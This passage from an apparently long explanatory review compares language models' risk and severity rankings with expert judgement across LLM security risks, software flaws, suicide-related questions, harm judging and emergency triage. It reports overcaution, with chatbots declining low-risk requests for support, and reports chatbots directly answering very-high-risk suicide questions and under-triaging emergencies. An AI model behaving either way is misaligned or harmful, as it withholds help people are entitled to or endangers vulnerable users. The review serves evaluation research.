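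A third model, GPT-5.2, compared every pair of hazards from different levels and agreed with the assigned order in 84% of cases. The number of hazards in each level implies 596 such pairs, so GPT-5.2 disagreed on about 95. The lower agreement may mean that 93.3% was a lucky result from a small sample, or that GPT-5.2 judges severity differently from people.

*CAPSafe* also asked nine models whether particular actions were safe. Most were very good at spotting severe hazards but did worse on the next level down, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside and putting a phone in water. Their caution didn't rise steadily with severity. But because models had assigned the severity levels, this shows a mismatch between models' scores and their decisions, and is weak evidence of whether either would match experts'.

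### Expert judgement and recorded incidents

Lambros and Wilson tested how far expert opinion agrees with recorded incidents, which might seem a more objective reference. They compared the OWASP practitioner survey with a ranking based on 6,639 reported incidents. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 risk categories, and a statistical model then estimated how common each category was, allowing for classification errors.

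Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The agreement was weak, and the interval includes zero, so it may be no better than chance. Only 17 of the 20 categories had enough suitable data for the comparison. The five largest disagreements were:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what an AI system remembers between sessions) | 4 | 16 |
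| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

The models only decided what kind of incident each report described. Nobody asked them which risks were worst, so this comparison doesn't test how well they judge risk. The incident ranking also measures frequency, not severity, so a risk that causes many small problems will rank above one that causes a single disaster.

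Lambros and Wilson offer reasons for each disagreement. Developers already defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, while experts still see very many ways to attempt one. Memory poisoning and attacks through MCP are too new for many incidents to have been recorded. Misinformation ranks high partly because one of the databases collects news reports about deepfakes and similar harms. Many of those reports describe harm done with AI, whereas the OWASP list covers weaknesses in language models.

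Prompt injection and misinformation each move 11 places, and if we treat the published ranks as a single ordering, each move lowers tau by at least 0.12. The effect on weighted tau depends on which ranking supplies the weights. With weights from the experts' ranks, prompt injection's fall lowers weighted tau by at least 0.34 and misinformation's rise lowers it by at least 0.10. With weights from the incident ranks, the reductions are at least 0.12 and 0.18, respectively. Before using a top-weighted measure here, a researcher would therefore have to decide whether the experts or the incidents are the better guide to which risks belong at the top.

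The incident counts also have problems. A reviewer checked 1,200 incidents by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. The share of correct labels ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could fit three categories, including misinformation, so misinformation's second place may partly reflect how the models labeled incidents that fit more than one category.

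Despite these errors, the existing labels ranked the categories in nearly the same order as the hand-checked labels did (rho = 0.918). Lambros and Wilson conclude that the ranking is robust to the choice of classifier, since none of the four newer sets of model labels they tried was clearly better. But rho gives a shift at the top of the list the same weight as an equal shift at the bottom. In a list of 20 categories, the most common one could fall to eleventh place with the rest staying in order, and rho would still be 0.917. Also, one of the analysts made all the hand-checked labels.

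Lambros and Wilson then combined the expert and incident rankings in two ways, one using only the order of the risks and the other also using how far apart they were. Tau between the two combined lists was about 0.87, but the top risk was prompt injection in one and sensitive information disclosure in the other.

If that tau covers the ten risks in the final list, it corresponds to three discordant pairs out of 45, the same number as each model has in the ten-hazard example. One of the three is the swap at the top, which by itself would lower tau by 0.04 and tau-AP by 0.22.

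In this case the larger penalty seems too harsh. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in both rankings, prompt injection ranked in the top three 99% of the time and sensitive information disclosure 95% of the time. Lambros and Wilson therefore report the two as tied for first. An organisation that can address both risks could use either list without losing anything, but if it can address only one, it has no firm basis for choosing which.

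### Software flaws

The most common practical use of such rankings is probably deciding which software flaws to fix first. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 384 real flaws using SSVC, a decision method that the US cybersecurity agency CISA helped develop. Users of SSVC answer four questions about a flaw: whether attackers are exploiting it, whether they could automate an attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how much it could harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. The answers lead to one of four decisions, listed here from least to most urgent: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend and Act.

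The models answered the four questions, and a fixed decision tree turned their answers into decisions. The best model depended on the measure:

| What the measure rewards or counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement (unweighted kappa) | Gemini was best, but all four models scored only 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Near agreement (weighted kappa) | DeepSeek was best, and the only one to reach the level usually called "fair" |
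| Flaws rated less urgent than the reference | Gemini had the most |

The two kappas can differ because only the weighted one counts a near miss as partial agreement. A model that rated most flaws one step too urgent would rarely match the reference exactly but would usually be close. Al Haddad and colleagues found that DeepSeek's errors were often of this kind.

Neither kappa shows whether a model misses the flaws that need immediate work. Gemini had the best exact agreement, with more than half of its decisions right, but it also rated flaws too low more often than the other three models. A team that fixes only the flaws marked Act might therefore prefer a model with a lower kappa and fewer misses, if the team could handle the extra false alarms. To choose, it would need to know each model's recall for the flaws marked Act in the reference.

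A model can be right more than half the time and still have a kappa of about 0.10, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Most flaws in the reference needed only tracking, so a model that often answers Track will be right fairly often by chance.

All four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it, whereas the models in the CIS Controls study gave lower ratings than people. Claude Mythos Preview also tended to overstate the severity of the flaws it found. Since language models don't always underestimate risk, a developer has to measure the direction of the error for each task rather than raise every rating.

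The reference in this study was only partly expert judgement. CISA had supplied answers to the first three questions. The fourth depends on the organisation, so the researchers assigned answers for an invented power plant, supermarket and leisure centre. The models did worst on this question. Their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.43, compared with 0.79 for the question about exploitation. The models may be poor at judging harm to people and organisations, or the descriptions of the settings may have given them too little information.

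The models are also old and mostly small, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Three of the four were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly for their low cost. The disagreement between the measures is more likely to last, because the measures count errors differently.

None of this shows how a model compares with a security analyst deciding what to fix. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found no controlled comparison with analysts' decisions as the outcome. They may have missed some work, because they searched an open index instead of the six databases they had planned to use, and only one person screened the results.

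Ullah and colleagues report that studies of prioritisation typically focus on the top of the list, using precision at k or the share of exploited flaws near the top. But these studies compare rankings with what attackers later did, not with what experts thought most serious. A flaw that attackers exploit widely may do little damage to a particular company, and a serious one may go unexploited because companies fixed it quickly. A model's ranking could therefore match later attacks well but expert judgement badly, or the reverse.

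Results can also depend on when the flaws became public. A model's training data may include older flaws and what happened to them, which would help it rank those flaws better than new ones. One study in the review tested this and found that models could do better on flaws published after their training data ended, so memory can't fully explain their performance. Ullah and colleagues recommend testing models on flaws published later than those used to develop the method, and reporting measures that account for rank as well as accuracy. They also call for a study of whether a model's explanations change the order in which analysts deal with flaws.

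## What do comparisons of ranked dangerous requests and harmful answers show?

Researchers can use the 30 questions about suicide from McBain's 2025 study to compare an expert ranking of risk with the ranking implied by a chatbot's answers. The implied ranking starts with the questions the chatbot answers directly least often. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that 13 psychiatrists and psychologists scored each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. McBain's team averaged the scores and sorted the questions into five levels. Questions about suicide statistics were typical of the lowest level, and requests for instructions of the highest.

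In this comparison, a direct answer to a very-high-risk question counts as a miss, and a refusal to answer a harmless question counts as a false alarm. False alarms presumably do much less harm than misses.

None of the three chatbots in the 2025 study answered any very-high-risk question directly. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions directly and Claude 69%, and both answered every very-low-risk question directly. Gemini gave far fewer direct answers, but its rate was similar for high-risk questions (20%) and very-low-risk ones (25%). A low overall rate of direct answers therefore doesn't show that a chatbot distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones.

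### Why directness is only a proxy

A direct answer gives specific information about what the person asked, whether or not that information is harmful. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of direct and nondirect replies to the same 30 questions. When someone with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, a reply that gave a crisis line's number counted as direct. A refusal that pointed to a suicide prevention organisation counted as nondirect, as did a reply saying that a web search had found nothing, although that chatbot may not have recognised any danger.

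Chatbots can also do harm by not answering directly. Petrova reports that ChatGPT often declined low-risk requests for support, such as questions about where to find help online. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, one study found evidence-based prevention advice in only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions, which may mean that developers have made chatbots too cautious.

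A chatbot may also refuse because of a single word, such as "firearm", without assessing the risk of the question. It would then score well on these 30 questions and badly on a reworded set. The proxy is most useful at the highest level, where clinicians thought that answering the question was itself dangerous.

### One question that an average can hide

*Beyond Simulations*, published in January 2026, repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models and on Ash, the mental-health chatbot. Each model received each question 100 times, and a language model classified each answer as direct or not. The table gives the percentage of direct answers.

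| Risk level | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Low | 5 | 89 to 93 | 89 to 93 | 89 to 93 | 26.6 |
| Medium | 10 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 18.3 |
| High | 5 | 33.6 | 78.8 | 56.2 | 0 |
| Very high | 6 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 | About 0 |

GPT-5.1 gave direct answers in 13.7% of its attempts at the six very-high-risk questions, but almost all of those answers were to a single question. It answered that question directly in 81 of 100 attempts, and gave only one direct answer in 500 attempts at the other five.

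The problem is even harder to see in averages over more questions. GPT-5.1 answered 67.7% of all questions directly, and would have answered 65.0% directly if it had always refused the unusual question.

Rank correlations don't show it either. If we rank the five levels by GPT-5.1's average rates, the only discordant pair is medium and high, so tau is 0.8. The unusual question doesn't change tau, because 13.7% is still by far the lowest of the five rates.

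Comparing individual questions helps only a little. The 30 questions form 349 pairs of questions from different risk levels. Suppose a model orders all of these pairs correctly, except that it answers one very-high-risk question more readily than all five high-risk ones. Five pairs are then discordant, and the model's score, the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones, is 0.97. Even if the model answered that question more readily than any other, the score would be 0.86.

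The error is easier to see at the top of the list. Of the six questions that GPT-5.1 was least willing to answer, at most five can be among the six that clinicians rated riskiest, so its recall at k = 6 is no higher than 0.83. A simpler check is the highest answer rate for any single very-high-risk question, which is 0% for GPT-5, 1% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The 81% rate doesn't prove that those 81 answers were harmful, but reviewers can use it to decide which answers to read first.

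### The comparison with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* concludes that Ash adjusted its directness to the clinicians' risk levels more appropriately than the GPT models did. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The conclusion holds for high-risk and very-high-risk questions, almost none of which Ash answered directly. But Ash answered very-low-risk questions less often than low-risk or medium-risk ones, which is the opposite of the clinicians' order.

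If the top two levels count as tied for Ash, its tau across the five levels is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.1 and 1 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Ash therefore ranks last by tau, although it was the most cautious with dangerous questions. GPT-5 gets a perfect score, even though it answered a third of high-risk questions directly. A company deciding whether a chatbot is safe also needs to know how often the chatbot answers such questions directly.

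The test probably also favours Ash because it counts caution as success, and Slingshot AI built Ash for conversations about mental health. The GPT models ran without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), which a company building a counselling product could have used to make them more cautious. The GPT figures could still be accurate, and Cantor's team, whose members don't work at Slingshot AI, has since found high rates of direct answers in other models.

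### Apps and direct access

Cantor and colleagues tested five models in March 2026, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each question 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the API, the direct connection developers use to build products. This produced 30,000 answers.

| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers through the website |
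|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

Through the API, the models answered high-risk questions slightly more often than questions in general. The implied ranking therefore set the six worst questions apart as unusually dangerous, but not the next five. On the websites, the answer rate fell at both levels. A ranking measured on a company's website may therefore not apply to the same model inside another company's product.

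Like GPT-5.1's 13.7%, the 24.8% figure is an average that could hide wide variation. It covers 30 combinations of five models and six questions, each tested 100 times. Every model might have answered every question directly about a quarter of the time, or eight combinations might account for all 743 direct answers. Developers could fix the second pattern more easily by working on particular questions, but it would be worse for anyone who happened to ask one of them.

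The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the answers here too. It had access to each question's risk level, which might have influenced its sorting. But human raters who could not see the level agreed with it on 289 of 300 answers, so any influence was probably small.

### Do models agree with clinicians at the extremes?

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* concludes that chatbots match expert judgement adequately when risk is very low or very high, but fail to distinguish the levels in between. Its conclusion about the extremes rests mainly on McBain's 30 questions, and two other studies in the review found errors there. In one, an early version of ChatGPT rated high-risk cases at around the 5th percentile of mental health professionals' ratings. In the other, which used cases of military veterans, three models together underrated the most acute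 cases and overrated the least acute.

These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. McBain's team measured whether chatbots declined to answer dangerous questions, while the other two studies asked chatbots to judge how much danger a person was in. A chatbot could refuse every request for instructions and still fail to recognise that someone who made no such request was close to suicide. Good results on ranked requests are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot ranks patients by risk.

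The review also covers only studies published up to 2025. Newer results make agreement on the most dangerous questions look less certain, since GPT-5.1 usually answered one of them directly and the five models in Cantor's study answered about a quarter of them through the API. The newer results also complicate the claim about the middle levels. GPT-5 answered fewer questions as the clinicians' risk rating rose, from 89% of low-risk questions to 62% of medium-risk and 34% of high-risk ones.

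### Ranking harmful answers

Researchers also ask models to judge the harm in answers that other models have already given. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* They gave three small models 984 prompts likely to provoke harmful output. Pairs of students ranked the three answers to each prompt from least to most harmful, marking harmless ones 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then did the same. Two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, ranked the answers to 85 of the prompts.

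Atil and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap (RBO) because the zeros made ordinary correlations unsuitable. The students scored 0.66 against the experts, Claude 0.57, GPT-4o 0.50 and Llama 0.44. The three models agreed more closely with one another, at 0.68 to 0.78, so agreement among models was a poor guide to agreement with people. But the students had an incentive to match expert opinion, since part of their course grade depended on how well a sample of their rankings agreed with those of two graders.

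RBO was designed to give the top ranks more weight, but Atil and colleagues set p close to 1 so that every rank would count about equally. A higher p puts less emphasis on the top of the list, although the paper states the opposite. With p near 1 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, RBO is the average overlap at depths one, two and three. Two random orderings of the same three answers would score 0.67 on average, which is higher than any model's score against the experts.

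These scores don't mean the models did worse than chance. If answers marked 0 dropped out of the lists, a judge that marked one answer harmful and an expert who marked three would have lists of different lengths, which could make the overlap much lower. The scores therefore mix disagreement about which answers were harmful with disagreement about which was worst. Atil and colleagues could have separated the two by also reporting how often each model chose the same worst answer as the experts.

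The models found fewer answers harmful than people did. Students marked 61% of one small model's answers as harmful, and Claude, which came closest, marked 56%. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) reports similar leniency in three models that rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, the models rated replies 0.61 to 0.86 points more favourably than expert suicidologists did, on a seven-point scale. The test's total score adds up the distances from the experts' ratings, so approving of a dangerous reply counts no more than an equally large error on a mildly unhelpful one.

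All these judges are old, and clearer instructions may help. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used a detailed scoring guide, VERA-MH, to rate the safety of simulated conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70, and a model using the same guide matched their consensus in the vast majority of cases.

### Stable rankings from judges who disagree

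Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, ranked 11 models by the harm in their answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other models acted as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. (The first two were also among the 11.) They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. SHARP combines the three judges' scores, s₁ to s₃, in a way that favours the most severe:

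combined score = 0.2 × ln((e^(s₁/0.2) + e^(s₂/0.2) + e^(s₃/0.2)) / 3)

If two judges give an answer 0.1 and the third gives it 0.9, the combined score is 0.69, whereas a plain average would be 0.37. The combined score is less likely to miss a harm that only one judge notices, but it also gives more weight to one judge's false alarm.

The four combined scores, h₁ to h₄, then produce a total risk for each answer:

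L = −Σ ln(1 − h)

A score of 0.5 on one kind of harm adds 0.69 to the total, and a score of 0.9 adds 2.30. SHARP ranks the models by their average L over the worst 5% of prompts, which is about 45 prompts per model. (Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk.)

The judges agreed only moderately about which prompts had produced the most harmful answers. Tau between pairs of judges averaged from 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the pair and the kind of harm, and was lowest for factual reliability. Yet the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed when Abhishek and colleagues left out one judge. Leaving out GPT-5.1 didn't change the ranking at all. Leaving out either of the other two judges gave a ranking with a tau of 0.89 against the original, which means that three of the 55 pairs of models switched order.

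As with the search systems, averaging over many items partly cancels disagreements about individual ones. The worst model also scored five times as high as the best, so modest errors could not change most of the order. Leaving out one judge keeps the other two, so this test would not detect a mistake that all three share. Abhishek and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones.

A stable ranking of models is also weak evidence that the judges can find the worst answers. Tau gives equal weight to all pairs of prompts, most of which lie outside the worst 5%. It would be more useful to report how many prompts any two judges both place among a model's 45 worst. A developer who wants to fix the most harmful answers needs the list of worst prompts more than the ranking of models.

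In SHARP, ranking the models by average risk over all the prompts gives almost the same order as ranking them by the worst 5% of cases. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, so tau is 0.96. The paper presents another pair, gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model, as an example where switching methods reverses the decision, but its own table ranks them seventh and eighth by both methods.

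### Other kinds of dangerous request

All the expert gradings of requests described here concern suicide. Researchers could test requests about biology, chemistry or computer security in the same way, but specialists in each field would have to grade them. None of the comparisons above scores a model against an expert severity ranking using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

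Ties would make such a score difficult to calculate. The clinicians rated their six worst questions at the same level, and a cautious model creates more ties by refusing many questions every time. GPT-5 never directly answered nine of the questions, including all six of the worst. Its recall at k = 6 could be anything from 0.5 to 1, depending on how one breaks the tie, even though it made no error on the very-high-risk questions.

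Asking models to compare questions in pairs would produce a finer ranking, and experts could compare the top-level questions the same way. But a model's stated ranking may not match how it responds when someone asks the questions, as *CAPSafe* suggests for household hazards. Researchers would therefore need to measure both the rankings and the responses, and have experts read the answers to the questions that matter most.

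## What do studies of severity grades and costly errors show?

Most studies of severity sort items into a few grades instead of ranking them fully, so many items tie. Some of the largest studies come from emergency medicine, where staff triage patients, or decide whom to treat first. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs immediate care) to level 5 (can safely wait). Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving too high a priority. At the urgent end of the scale, under-triage is a miss and over-triage is a false alarm.

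The top grade is often rare. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, studied 228,104 visits by children to two Californian emergency departments. Clinicians assigned level 1 to only 2.3% of visits, and levels 3 and 4 to 74%. Any measure that weights all cases equally depends mostly on the middle grades in such data.

### Which child is sicker?

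Narang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the notes on two children with different levels and asked which child was more urgent. It was right for 73% of 114,052 pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.46 if we leave out ties. Its accuracy rose with the gap between the levels:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Level 2 | | 78% | 88% | 94% |
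| Level 3 | | | 65% | 81% |
| Level 4 | | | | 70% |

The model did worst at telling level 1 from level 2, the comparison that matters most when a department has one free resuscitation bay. These errors hardly affect its overall accuracy. Each child appeared in one pair, so level 1 children were in only 4.7% of the pairs. If the model had got all of those pairs wrong, its overall accuracy would still have been about 68%. Half of all the pairs compared level 3 with level 4.

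Model error may not fully explain the 61%, because clinicians wrote the notes after the triage decision, and a child's condition can change in between. In 217 pairs where one child died within 30 days, the model was at least as good as the clinicians' triage levels at identifying that child.

Age also made a large difference. The model chose correctly 89% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only 52% of the time, little better than chance, when the adolescent was sicker. A hospital that looked only at the 73% figure would not know that the model tends to miss seriously ill adolescents.

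### High agreement, missed emergencies

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots. They deliberately made the top risk grade common by including 50 questions each at low, moderate and high risk. Respiratory physicians rated on a five-level scale how urgently each answer told the patient to seek care, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

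| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Exact match with the reference level | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |

Researchers often describe a kappa above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Yet Grok told the patient to seek less urgent care than needed (under-triage) in 11 of 50 emergencies, and even ChatGPT did so in four. The three chatbots rank in the same order by kappa and by under-triage, so someone choosing between them would pick ChatGPT either way. The choice of measure does affect whether any of the three seems good enough. Xiao and colleagues concluded that none should decide on emergency care by itself.

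A chatbot can miss every emergency and still have a high kappa. Suppose it tells all 50 emergency patients to see a doctor the same day instead of going to hospital immediately, but grades the other 100 questions correctly. If those 100 are spread evenly over the remaining four levels, its kappa would be 0.91 with quadratic weights, which is higher than Gemini's. With linear weights, which penalise small errors relatively more, it would be 0.79.

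The published under-triage rates for high-risk questions may also be too low, because the categories don't add up to 50 answers for each model. ChatGPT has 42 acceptable recommendations and four under-triaged ones, which leaves four answers unexplained. Gemini has six unexplained answers and Grok has eight. These can't be over-triage, since no level is more urgent than the top one. Some may have given no recommendation, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave only two, three and six such answers across all 150 questions. If the rest were under-triage, the true rates would be at least 12%, 22% and 26%.

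### Different kinds of error

The largest comparison of models, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. It compared the models' triage levels with those the physicians on duty had assigned.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.467 | 59.4% |
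| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| Qwen | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| Grok | 0.261 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives Claude a kappa of 0.467, but its results give 0.402. A separate comparison on identical patients put Claude 0.074 behind DeepSeek, which supports the lower figure.)

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often, so Gemini's errors were presumably smaller on average. GPT-5 Instant comes last on kappa but fourth on exact agreement, so the choice of measure changes the order of the models, unlike in the respiratory study.

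All seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did on average, but some were not at all cautious when judging whether patients needed admission to hospital. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted, even though its average triage level was the closest of the seven to the physicians'. A model can therefore have a small average error and still miss many admissions. Qwen caught about 79% of admissions but would also have admitted about 43% of the patients whom physicians sent home. Claude caught about 75% and would have admitted only 24% of those sent home. The paper's descriptions of GPT-5 Thinking are inconsistent, with one passage reporting a strong lean towards missed admissions and another reporting fairly balanced errors.

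Nedos and colleagues don't report how many level 1 patients each model missed. The closest figure they give is Claude's F1 score for sending patients to the shock room, which takes the hospital's most critical patients. That score was 0.185, compared with 0.872 for ophthalmology. Some records lacked vital signs, which would have made critical patients harder to recognise.

A smaller study found a clear reversal between how raters ranked on kappa and how they ranked on detecting critical patients. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with paediatric specialists on 1,505 children in Istanbul. No child was at level 1, partly because the study excluded ambulance and trauma cases, so "critical" here means level 2.

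| | Kappa | Exact agreement | Critical children missed (of 129) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.42 | 53.1% | 81 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.69 | 76.1% | 22 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 0.31 | 47.0% | 3 | 213 |

The nurses did better than Grok on kappa and exact agreement, but they missed 81 critical children, while Grok missed three. Grok is preferable to the nurses if missing a critical child is at least 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and preferable to ChatGPT if it is at least ten times as bad. Many doctors would probably accept the first ratio, and perhaps the second, if the department could handle 213 extra urgent cases.

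The published kappas call for some caution, because kappa calculated from the paper's table of nurses' ratings is 0.35 without weights and 0.66 with quadratic weights, and neither matches the reported 0.42. The nurses' average error was also smaller than Grok's (0.49 levels against 0.58), so the comparison between them doesn't depend on kappa alone.

### When a few cases decide the result

Under-triage rates have their own weakness, because they may rest on very few cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after the tool's launch in January 2026. Among cases with one clearly correct answer, the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the mildest cases, but it got 93% of semi-urgent and 77% of urgent cases right. Its overall accuracy on these cases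 was 66%, which does not show that the errors were concentrated at the two ends of the scale.

The 52% comes from 64 answers to only four case descriptions, which covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool under-triaged the case in 28 of 32 asthma answers and five of 32 diabetes answers. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool under-triaged none of them in 128 answers. Pooling all the emergencies would reduce the rate to 17%. The asthma result is still alarming, but neither percentage measures how often the tool would miss emergencies among its real users.

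The test format may have contributed to the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that models behave differently when they choose a letter than when they write freely. In ordinary use, the tool could have told the asthma patient to see a doctor within a day but go to hospital at once if a particular sign appeared.

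Studies also define errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. It suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition, which counted only potentially harmful under-triage. Rates from two studies are directly comparable only if both count the same errors.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) measured emergency under-triage as its main outcome. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so staff could not have caught these errors by checking only the cases where a chatbot reported low confidence.

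### Giving errors a cost

Researchers can give each error a weight and add up the weights, instead of reporting the top grade separately. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, had experts rate possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). Recommending an action rated 1 or leaving out one rated 9 is a severe harm. A severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate harm eight times as much. The researchers chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, which is useful but isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

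Severity is worth measuring separately from error rate because two models that make equally many mistakes can differ in how bad the worst ones are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scored the severity of errors made by 21 models with downloadable weights, from 0 to 4. It summarized each model's scores with a statistic from earthquake research that describes how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. Differences in error rate left 64.5% of the variation in this statistic unexplained.

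Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, estimated a separate cost for each of 15,000 questions. They used best–worst scaling, in which a judge sees four items at a time and picks the two extremes. Here the judges were language models, and they picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, so the method is efficient. Lei and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices from 18,750 sets of four, which gave each question a value u(i), and then turned the values into costs:

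cost(i) = 2 × e^(u(i) − median u)

The questions' costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a median of 2 and an average of 5.1, so a small number of questions account for much of the total. The size of these differences is open to doubt because a Bradley–Terry value reflects how consistently judges call one item worse than another. If every judge agreed that one error was slightly worse than another, the fit would put their values far apart, and the exponential would turn that gap into a large difference in cost.

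Lei and colleagues compared the models' ranking of 1,500 questions by cost with a ranking by 25 master's and doctoral students, and Spearman's rho between the two was 0.71. A further test found more agreement than chance would produce among questions from the same source, so the students and models agreed on more than which types of question were riskier. But the students were not experts in medicine, law or the other fields covered. Rho also treats disagreements the same wherever they fall in the ranking. Because the score depends so heavily on the highest-cost questions, it needs a check on whether people would choose the same ones.

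### How UtilityAUC works

Half of the questions in UtilityBench have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or contain a false assumption, so the right response is to refuse or ask for clarification. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer incurs the question's penalty, and a needless refusal loses 2 points.

These scores imply how sure a model should be before it answers. If a question has an answer and the cost of an error is L, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). This threshold is 48% for a question about the legal definition of hearsay, with a cost of 4.77, and 97% for a question with the highest cost. At the median cost of 2, the threshold is zero, so a model should always attempt an answer.

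UtilityAUC also takes account of which responses the model is most confident about. It sorts the n responses by confidence, keeps the first k and replaces the others with refusals. It then averages the total score over every k from 0 to n, and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. The response at position j ends up with a weight of

(n − j + 1/2) / n²

In a list of ten, the first response has 19 times the weight of the last, so a costly error matters most when the model was sure about it. The weights fall in equal steps because every cut-off counts equally, as they did when the attention budget could be any size.

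In the main comparison of 20 models, however, this weighting could not separate serious errors from minor ones. Most of the models don't reveal their internal probabilities, so Lei and colleagues gave every answer a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0. All of a model's answers therefore had the same weight. On a subset of 3,000 questions, they also tried the confidence that five models stated in words. This raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07, so the stated confidence contained some useful information about which answers to trust.

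### Refusals or error costs?

GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 61.7%. Yet Gemini had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.823 against 0.730. Lei and colleagues present this as a case where the more accurate model is less useful once errors have different costs. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of responses:

| Response | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
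|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5,620 | 4,630 |
| Proper refusal | 4,680 | 6,890 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 1,680 | 1,170 |
| Answer to a question that needed a refusal | 2,820 | 610 |
| Needless refusal | 200 | 1,700 |

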